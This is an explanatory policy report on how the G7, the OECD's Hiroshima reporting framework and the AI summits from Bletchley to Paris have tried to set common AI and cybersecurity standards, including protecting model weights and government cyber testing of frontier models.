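# How democratic states have tried to agree common AI and cybersecurity standards, and where the attempts stall

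## What a common AI standard is and how governments agree one

Since 2023, several democratic governments have tried to write common rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have worked through summits, treaties, a network of government testing bodies and joint advice on cybersecurity. Much of this work has taken place in the G7, the forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. The G7 has no treaty, no permanent secretariat and no power to bind its members. At the G7's June 2026 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron announced a "platform for cooperation" through which democracies would set common AI standards, including in cybersecurity.

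"Standards" in an announcement like that could mean political principles, technical standards, shared test methods or legal duties. These differ greatly in how much they require of governments and companies.

### Four things that go by the name

One example of a requirement is that a developer must stop anyone stealing its model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards. In a May declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the members' national cyber agencies, described AI systems as "high-value targets" and listed the theft of sensitive data among the risks to them.

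As a political principle, the requirement might be that developers of advanced AI should protect their models against theft. Ministers can agree to that fairly easily because it doesn't require any particular security measure. A company with a keycard on the server room door and one with an underground vault could both say they comply. The G7's digital and technology ministers were working at this level in September 2023, when they backed guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems (*G7 広島 AI プロセス G7 デジタル・技術閣僚声明*, 2023).

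A technical standard is a published specification of requirements or test methods. For AI models, a standard can divide a security requirement into clauses that an engineer can check, such as encrypting the weights in storage, preventing any employee from copying them alone, logging every access, keeping the log for a year, and capping the rate at which data can leave the servers. Specialist bodies write these standards, including ISO and IEC for the world, CEN and CENELEC for Europe, and ETSI, which grew out of European telecoms. Companies usually follow them by choice until a law or a contract refers to them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group thought such standards might give countries a shared and solid way to secure models. It suggested that governments look at existing standards and those being drafted, which is some way short of agreeing on a common one.

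A shared test method lets developers choose their own security measures but specifies how to test them. To test the protection of model weights, for example, testers might give a team of hired attackers an ordinary employee's login and ten working days, then record whether they stole the weights and, if they failed, how far they got. Two governments that run the same test can compare their results, though they may still disagree about what counts as a pass.

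A legal duty adds a penalty. It might read, "A provider shall secure its model's weights against theft. The regulator may inspect the provider, and may fine it." The EU's AI Act already contains a similar duty, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is too vague for a company to act on, but a technical standard can spell out the measures, and a test can show whether they work. Under EU law, if a company follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal), regulators presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law.

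Governments that have agreed only on the principle have therefore put off most of the decisions: which measures, which test, what pass mark, and who enforces it.

### How a G7 text comes about

Leaders do little of the drafting. Each has a personal representative, or sherpa, who carries out most of the negotiation before the summit with help from deputies for foreign affairs and finance, as the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* explains. Ministerial meetings and working groups supply the sherpas with commitments. Every member must then agree to the final communiqué. Agreement can take long negotiation even at the G7's youth forum, where all the negotiators once stayed up until three in the morning, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *Practicalities and principles of consensus*.

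Consensus means that any member can block a sentence. BloombergQuint's *A Guide to the G-7 Communique* (2018) describes how drafters usually handle an objection. They can record the disagreement in the joint text, sometimes with a phrase such as "national circumstances", which lets one government take a different approach without abandoning the text. If that fails, the host can replace the communiqué with a chair's statement, a summary that no other member has to approve.

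Hosts can also keep disputes off the agenda. Before the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada indicated that there would be no overarching communiqué, only statements on particular issues. According to Chatham House's *It's time to rethink the G7* (2025), Prime Minister Mark Carney designed the agenda around American sensitivities and left out trade, climate change, global health threats and poverty. AI stayed on the agenda as an economic opportunity, and was among the subjects on which Carney hoped for some consensus with Washington.

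GZERO Media's *What's the role of the G7 in a G-Zero world* treats the missing communiqué at Kananaskis as a break with precedent and attributes it largely to trade disputes between the US and the other members. But Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, lists five consecutive summits, from 2002 to 2006, at which the host summarised the discussion instead. Koch knew of no summit up to 2017 where the leaders had prepared a declaration and then failed to agree on it once they met. No other government has endorsed the wording of a chair's statement, but the statement is weak evidence that talks collapsed, since the host may have planned it for months.

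The 2026 G7 summit in Evian shows that members can still agree texts when they want to. *The G7 delivered, and displayed its limitations* (2026), from the French policy institute IDDRI, counted nine consensus documents from the summit, none of which was a declaration on frontier AI.

Such texts are not legally binding, but the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracks whether members keep the promises in them. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports 74 percent compliance with the AI and quantum commitments of the 2018 and 2025 summits, with the US at 76 percent. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis alone, the average is 91 percent, with the US at 84 percent. These scores are respectable, but every member had a chance to veto the promises, and a government that expects to break one has good reason to remove it from the draft.

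### Forms of agreement, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Who has to agree | What a government takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's statement | The host alone | Nothing |
| Open call for signatures | Whoever chooses to sign | Public support for a text, often one that somebody else wrote |
| Joint declaration | Every participating government, word for word | A political promise |
| Technical standard | The members of a standards body, under its own rules | Nothing at first; detailed requirements once a law or contract refers to it |
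| Mutual recognition | The governments that join the arrangement | A duty to accept each other's test results or certificates without repeating the tests |
| Treaty | Each state that ratifies it | An obligation under international law |

The first and third rows are easy to confuse in news reports, but readers can usually tell them apart by the grammatical subject. The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), a joint declaration of 29 May, opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". After the same ministers met online in October, France issued a chair's statement. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) quotes it at length in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, and in that text the French presidency "recognised" the global nature of the risks.

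The ranking is rough. A technical standard does not bind any government when it is published, and it ranks above a declaration only because it is precise enough for a law or purchasing contract to adopt in full. A standard that every large company follows could easily have more effect than a treaty that few states ratify. Mutual recognition requires the most trust, because a government relies on a foreign laboratory's work for its own security. It also requires both sides to already test for the same thing in the same way. Allied states recognize each other's certificates for some kinds of security testing.

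### The four G7 channels that touch AI security

If the G7 wanted a common rule on protecting weights, it would first have to decide who should draft it. 春夏冬 reports that the French presidency listed four existing channels in a footnote to the October statement.

The Digital and Technology Working Group belongs to the digital ministers' track, where the G7 has done most of its work on AI itself. The Cybersecurity Working Group consists of the national cyber agencies, and its output is the most technical of the four groups'. In its May 2026 declaration, it pointed to a list, negotiated by Germany and Italy, of the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI. Such a bill is a machine-readable inventory of a system's components. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, led the group in 2026, and the United States takes over for 2027.

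The Cyber Expert Group draws its members from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, and works on the security of the financial system. Its statement on AI, which HM Treasury (2025) published that October, encourages governments to monitor the technology, work with companies and academics, and deal with new cybersecurity risks. The statement is a principle in the sense above, since it sets no measures or tests. The last channel, the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, is named after the site of Japan's 2016 summit. It belongs to the foreign ministries and treats cybersecurity as a matter of diplomacy.

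If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, all four channels would be involved because none covers the whole problem. The cyber agencies would ask how it got in, the digital ministries what the developer should have done, the financial authorities whether banks were now exposed, and the foreign ministries how to respond to the state behind the theft. The leaders' instructions at Evian also involved more than one channel. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

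### Why governments want common rules, and why cybersecurity became urgent

A company can train an AI model in California, run it from servers in Ireland and sell it in Japan, so a rule that applies in only one of those places leaves gaps in the others. The French presidency made the same point in October when it called the opportunities and risks of frontier models global by nature.

Duplicating rules and tests costs companies and governments time and money. Kirton argues that technology firms want a coordinated G7 approach so that they do not face eight sets of regulations, one for each of the seven countries and one for the EU. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, needed five months to design, build and secure a single test network.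 The seven governments could share such work instead of each repeating it. Britain and the United States already share some testing. In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of the model Kimi K3.

A security flaw that one country leaves open can also hurt others, because they run much of the same software over connected networks. The Cybersecurity Working Group made this argument about telecoms, where it saw the growing interdependence of networks as a systemic risk. The argument is stronger for stolen model weights, since the thief can use them against anybody.

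These interests are real but unequal, because the country where the leading developers are based gives up more freedom by accepting a common rule than a country that mostly buys their products. In an essay written on 16 June, during the Evian summit, Kirton wrote that American and allied interests were converging and called for a common approach to regulation. The summit closed a day later without agreement on one.

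In 2026, AI models became better at breaking into computers. AISI measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks without human help. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Kirton writes that the model's release shocked every G7 leader, because it showed how exposed their military, government and private systems were.

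AISI then built Zero Energy, the network that took five months. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the report by the institute's cyber team, describes it as an enterprise network with no deliberately planted route to compromise, so a model has to find its own way in. Constantin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. AISI also notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. It does show roughly what capability a thief with the weights would have, which makes the sample requirement about theft much more relevant in practice.

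In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of November experts could see a surge in the number of flaws that vendors were finding and fixing, but no matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were mostly using freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A common standard for frontier developers would do little about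 the open models already in circulation. The useful standards against those attacks are older ones on patching software and securing networks.

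## The Hiroshima AI Process: a voluntary code with public reports

The G7 began its main work on advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, at its May 2023 summit in Japan, which held the presidency that year. ChatGPT had been released six months earlier. On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two texts for organisations that develop advanced AI: 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct that expands them into 11 actions. They also promised to keep both up to date as the technology changed.

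In December the digital ministers combined the code with principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and the leaders endorsed the package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first AI policy package agreed by the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. All seven governments and the EU had accepted the same text on what frontier developers should do, and they have rarely done so since.

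### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Some of the actions, which CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists in a line each, concern labels for AI-generated content or the use of AI on global problems. These are the ones that matter most for frontier models and security:

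- **Action 1:** Look for risks before and after release, and reduce them. This includes testing by outsiders, with attention to whether a model could help someone build weapons or hack computers, or could copy itself.
- **Action 2:** After release, keep watching for weaknesses, incidents and misuse.
- **Action 4:** Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
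- **Action 5:** Write a risk management policy, follow it and disclose it.
- **Action 6:** Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, including for model weights.
- **Action 10:** Help to develop international technical standards, and use them.

The code sets no level of danger at which a developer has to stop. The nearest thing to a limit is a general instruction not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, and each developer decides what counts as substantial. Each jurisdiction may also implement the code's actions in its own way.

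### How the reporting works

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers in Trento promised to find a way to monitor the code. They turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies that already had AI principles, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer. The reporting system opened on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

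Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The organisation fills in the questionnaire and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. In the original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, most answers were free text with no length limit. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, count 39 questions in seven sections, including one on identifying risks and another on managing them and keeping information secure.

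OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand". It warns readers that a listing does not endorse the organisation or certify that it complies with the code. Organisations must report again at least every 12 months.

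The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if its answers prove inaccurate or if it has acted inconsistently with them. But the OECD doesn't look for such discrepancies itself, so someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or a regulator, would have to find them first.

### What one answer tells a reader

Question 2g in the original questionnaire is the most relevant to preventing model theft. In it, the OECD asks how an organisation protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights", and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

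OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the fuller replies. OpenAI treats unreleased weights as core intellectual property and gives access only to people whose roles require it. It has a dedicated insider threat team, an independent audit at least once a year, and a board committee that oversees the whole programme. It also names the general security frameworks its practices align with, such as ISO 27001.

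That is a good deal more than a bare principle. It is also well short of a technical standard, as a comparison with the sample clauses for protecting weights makes clear:

| Sample requirement | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights in storage | "Cryptographic protections", without saying what they cover |
| Let no employee copy the weights alone | Access limited by role; no mention of a second person's approval |
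| Log every access and keep the log for a year | Real-time security monitoring; no retention period |
| Cap the rate at which data can leave | Guarantees of network isolation among its published measures; no cap |
| Hire attackers to test the defences | Continuous exercises with outside firms such as SpecterOps; no results |

Readers can learn from this answer who is responsible for security at OpenAI and roughly how the company organises it. The answer is also a public statement that OpenAI attested was true, so the company would have to explain it if it emerged that any engineer could download an unreleased model.

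A reader can't learn whether OpenAI's defences would hold. The company doesn't say how many people have access, which attackers it has prepared for, or whether a team hired to test the defences has ever reached the weights. It is sensible to withhold some of this, because a detailed description of the defences would help attackers. But OpenAI could have named its auditor and said whether the audit found serious problems without revealing much about the defences.

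OpenAI's answer on risk thresholds has a similar gap. It says that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and that one with a "Critical" score needs them before the company develops it further. The report does not explain what a model must be able to do to reach either score. OpenAI defines the scores in its own Preparedness Framework, which it can revise.

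Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day, is even harder to use. Almost every answer directs the reader to a section of the company's website. The entire reply to question 2g consists of links to sections on cybersecurity, insider threats and risk assessment. The OECD checks only that the links work, which they do. Anthropic has since rewritten parts of the site, and its *Voluntary Commitments* page now refers to SB 53, a Californian law enacted after the company filed its report. Anyone who follows the links from April 2025 therefore finds a later description of Anthropic's practices and can't tell from the report what has changed.

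### What researchers found when they compared the reports

The OECD set up the framework partly to make companies' practices comparable. Its study *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers the first 20 submissions and relies on what the organisations wrote about themselves. In announcing the results, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were using more sophisticated tests.

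Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, reviewed 24 reports and were less satisfied. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Some answered as developers and others as users of somebody else's model. A customer comparing two suppliers might find a company policy from one and a product description from the other.

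Bogen and colleagues also found that companies described their safety tests but rarely gave numbers such as error rates or benchmark scores, and that most did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. One reason was that many items on the questionnaire took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without explaining how. The large model developers, which face the closest scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to existing documents instead.

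The study also found benefits, mostly inside the companies. Filling in the form gave staff a reason to find gaps, settle who was responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. These gains are plausible, but the evidence for them is largely what participants told the researchers. The researchers also surveyed 110 people, recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, and about half knew of the framework but not in detail. If people who follow AI policy closely enough to answer such a survey are no more familiar with it than that, few customers are likely to be choosing suppliers based on these reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. These ties do not seem to have softened the findings about the large developers.

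Ranking the participants would be one way to make the reports easier to use. Bogen and colleagues recount that University of Tokyo researchers put the idea to 11 participating organisations and met objections. A company that expects to rank near the bottom has little reason to take part voluntarily.

### Kananaskis and the turn to adoption

The first reports had been out for barely two months when the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in June 2025. Their statement on AI, *AI for Prosperity*, was mainly about getting more people to use the technology. The leaders promised a competition to bring AI into government services and a roadmap to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt it, and they addressed the electricity this would need. They still wanted AI to be secure and trustworthy, but they did not ask frontier developers for firmer answers or set them any new task.

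Canada, which held the presidency, had economic and diplomatic reasons to emphasise adoption. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, argued days before the summit that Canada had focused too much on warnings and regulation and needed to make sure its economy benefited from AI. Small firms tend to adopt new technology late, and a government can do more about that than about the inner workings of a frontier laboratory. Adoption was also an AI subject on which Washington could readily agree.

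The objection to the shift is that an adoption plan does not fix the code's weaknesses. After the summit, the OECD still had 20 reports that it could not vouch for, and the G7 still had no common view of when a model becomes too dangerous to release. Ten months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack. The leaders could hardly have predicted when this would happen, but their own code had listed offensive hacking among the risks to watch since 2023, and they could have covered both adoption and security in the summit text.

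Governments did act on what they had promised. The G7 Research Group's average of 91 percent for the Kananaskis AI, quantum and digital commitments is high, but the percentage needs some unpacking. The group's analysts select commitments from a summit and score each member on each one: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They then convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

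percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

The G7 would score 50 percent if every member had started on every promise but finished none. The 91 percent corresponds to an average of +0.82, which is close to full compliance. The 74 percent for the AI and quantum commitments of 2018 and 2025 corresponds to +0.48, roughly an even mix of promises kept and promises half kept, so it does not mean that members kept three-quarters of their promises.

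Promises to run a competition or publish a roadmap are also fairly easy to keep, since a government can do either on its own. The scores are also only for governments, and nobody scores the companies on the 11 actions.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a new questionnaire on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7 digital ministers met in Paris. The OECD (2026) said it wanted to broaden participation, especially among small and medium-sized enterprises, which fits the turn to adoption. Organisations from seven countries had tested the new form. The form separates model developers, companies that build applications on a model, and companies that only use one, so that each can focus on the questions that apply to it.

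The biggest change in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is that tick boxes have replaced many of the blank text boxes. Question 11 covers cybersecurity, and its options include encrypting models, keeping weights in access-controlled environments, logging access to sensitive resources and vetting staff before hiring them. Another question covers AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with some independence. Companies that build or use agents can tick the controls they apply, such as limits on an agent's tools or a way for a person to interrupt it. They can also tick "Not currently implemented".

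This should make comparison easier. A researcher can now count how many developers say they use special hardware to protect their weights, instead of searching through pages of prose. But a tick gives little information about how strong a measure is. A company with a keycard lock on its server room and one with an underground vault can both tick "Restrict physical access". Companies also describe their main security measures in a free-text box, where the old problems can recur. A company may also skip the individual cybersecurity boxes and describe its overall approach under "Other".

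Question 1A comes closest to addressing limits. In it, the OECD asks how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless it reduces them. A footnote refers to the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. This is an improvement on the original form, which had only a general question about classifying risks. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company without formal thresholds may describe how it makes decisions instead.

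### Who reports, and who stays away

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025, and the total under the original form eventually reached 25. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0, and its public list shows four more from November.

The growth has less to do with frontier AI than those figures suggest, since only a handful of the reporting organisations train frontier models. Nine of the 31 are French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, whereas no French organisation had reported under the original form. The French reports came after a year in which France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Japan supplied seven reports in each round, as 春夏冬 points out, and the list also includes a South Korean preparatory school. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy has reported in either round, though both countries belong to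 the G7 and Italy's presidency commissioned the framework.

Several of the most important developers took part from the start, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reporting in 2025. Meta and xAI appear in neither round, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank pledged to report under version 2.0 but had no report on the list by the end of November. More than 50 organisations made that pledge in May, and fewer than half of them had a report on the list six months later.

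The yearly deadline also seems flexible. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first reports date from April 2025 and their next ones from October 2026, almost 18 months later. The OECD lists Anthropic's second report under the second quarter of 2026, so the publishing schedule may explain part of the delay.

More governments than companies have joined. In May 2024, Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries, including G7 members, that support the aims of the process. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counted 57 countries and one region in October 2025. 春夏冬 reports that membership had reached 69 countries plus the EU by August 2026.

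Joining the Friends Group requires very little of a government. The group's plan for 2026, summarised by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, consists of voluntary activities such as workshops, seminars and studies of how the reporting framework fits with national rules. When Bogen and colleagues checked, the eligibility rules for reporting excluded organisations from 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The group has not given the code any more force, but it has spread the code's vocabulary widely, which may help if governments later negotiate something firmer.

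### Is a voluntary code worth having?

The best argument for the Hiroshima process is that it has lasted. It has continued through four G7 presidencies and a change of administration in Washington, and in May 2026 the United States joined the other members in praising the revised questionnaire. The framework was also available when France looked for existing work to build on in its October chair's statement. A binding code would have needed the same unanimous consent, which all eight parties seem unlikely to have given. Several leading American developers have also publicly described their security and risk policies in answer to a common set of questions, although the G7 process did not legally require them to.

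That argument explains why governments chose a voluntary code, but it doesn't show that the code makes models safer. A developer can comply with the reporting rules while setting its danger threshold as high as it likes, or setting none. The OECD won't be able to tell from the form whether the developer's defences are poor. Companies that don't take part lose only a logo on a web page, so the framework has the least influence on the developers that care least about their reputation for safety.

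Some improvements would not require a treaty. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them and what the audit found. They also want each answer to include a minimum set of details, and suggest that governments take good reports into account when buying or funding AI. That incentive would give companies that don't take part a commercial reason to join. Stricter questions alone might drive away some companies that already report.

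It is uncertain how many companies would leave, but the industry may tolerate firm rules better than the G7's caution implies. Anthropic now has both a voluntary safety policy, which it says reflects what it believes best practice should be, and a compliance framework for California's SB 53. The framework covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The Hiroshima code covers those subjects too, but California's attorney general can sue a developer that violates SB 53.

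## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, two days after the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima code. It invited far more governments than the G7 has members, including China. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 (co-hosted by Britain), Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced a text for governments to sign. From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of countries signing rose from 28 to 90, and the warnings about frontier models disappeared from the texts.

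### Bletchley: 28 countries and the word "catastrophic"

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. The participating governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

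A government could sign the Bletchley Declaration without changing its laws. The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build up the scientific evidence and develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each government would write its own. They also recognised that approaches might differ with "national circumstances", the phrase G7 drafters use to let a member take a different approach. They noted that cooperation on common codes of conduct, such as the one the G7 had just finished, could be relevant "where appropriate".

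Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, that Russia was notably absent.

China's signature got much of the attention, but China did not attend the meeting that produced the summit's most concrete result. On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain recorded the outcome in a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). According to Singh and colleagues, the governments and companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, partly through new AI safety institutes. The commitment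 to act therefore came from a smaller group than the one that had agreed on the danger.

### Seoul: thresholds, and promises from companies

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), agreed by leaders at the Seoul summit, lists the same participants as the Bletchley testing session: the G7 members, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. China, India and Brazil did not sign. The leaders called for more AI safety institutes and a network to connect them, and governments set up the network later that year.

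Ministers from a larger group met the next day. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' separate statement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the signatories committed to working out shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to making their safety tests compatible.

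The ministers' promise on shared thresholds comes closer to a common standard than any other in the four summits' texts. A shared threshold is a pass mark, and setting one is among the decisions that governments put off when they agree only on principles. The ministers don't seem to have agreed on any thresholds. The New Delhi declaration contains none, and in May 2026 the OECD was still asking each company how it defined its own.

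The companies' written commitments went further. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. The framework had to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would tell that a model was approaching that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

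The Hiroshima code has no such stopping rule or deadline. But the commitments are also voluntary, and each company chooses its own threshold, so two firms could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that many of the signatories had kept the promise by the time of the Paris summit. It gives no count, names no company that missed the deadline and does not define compliance. This evidence is thin, and it probably concerns the part of the promise that is easiest to check, which is whether a document is on a website. CSIS also noted that none of the companies presented its framework at the summit for which it was due, and that they talked about new products instead.

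The promise to stop is far harder to check because it matters only when a model reaches the threshold, and the company that wrote the threshold usually decides whether that has happened, as OpenAI does with its "High" and "Critical" scores. A serious audit of the Seoul commitments would have to establish when each signatory published its framework, whether its thresholds were specific enough for a model to fail them, and whether an outsider had seen the signatory apply them to a real model. Counting published frameworks addresses only the first of these.

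### Paris: one text, two refusals

France shifted the summit's focus to investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries, and called its event the AI Action Summit. The final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet.

The signatories of the 2025 Paris summit declaration aimed to narrow digital divides by making AI more accessible, and to make the technology "transparent", "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. They also addressed AI's energy use, which the summits had not discussed before. The main concrete result was a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, including China, India and the EU, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

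The wording of the Paris declaration was settled before the summit, so neither the United States nor the United Kingdom walked out of a negotiation there. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump returned to office, and reported that American officials looked unlikely to sign it. On 7 February the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went to member states as the text "to be adopted" at the summit, with a minor change to the title. The signatories endorsed a version identical to the leaked draft, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. France therefore kept its text even though it knew, or could have known, that the United States was unlikely to sign.

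The United States never formally explained why it refused to sign the declaration. The Law Gazette notes that it declined to give reasons, and CSIS wrote only that the US "reportedly" disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public guide to its reasons is the vice president's speech on the summit's second day.

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit companies that already dominate. He added that American AI must stay free of "ideological bias". His most specific complaints concerned two EU laws that the Paris statement did not create. These were the Digital Services Act, which has rules on taking down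 content, and the data protection regulation, whose compliance costs he thought were driving small firms out of Europe. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

Vance asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and said that America wanted partners, so he was not rejecting international rules altogether. He might have accepted a text about growth and adoption, but one with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title was a poor fit for an administration campaigning against diversity programmes and climate policy at home.

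Britain refused to sign the declaration. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal with the harder questions about national security. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) replied in almost the same words. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

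Britain signed a separate agreement about sustainability on the same trip, so it could not have objected to sustainability as such. The British account is otherwise hard to test, because the government has given no example of a sentence it wanted to add. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

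Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". Britain did rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days, which supports the claim that ministers were concerned about security. But Britain was also trying to avoid a quarrel over Trump's new steel tariffs, and UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain's actions in New Delhi a year later make the official explanation look even weaker.

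No single edit to the declaration could have persuaded both Britain and the United States to sign it. Firmer language on global governance might have satisfied Britain, but it would have given the United States another reason not to sign. Cutting inclusion and the environment might have helped persuade the United States, but it would have removed the subjects that France had invited a hundred countries to discuss.

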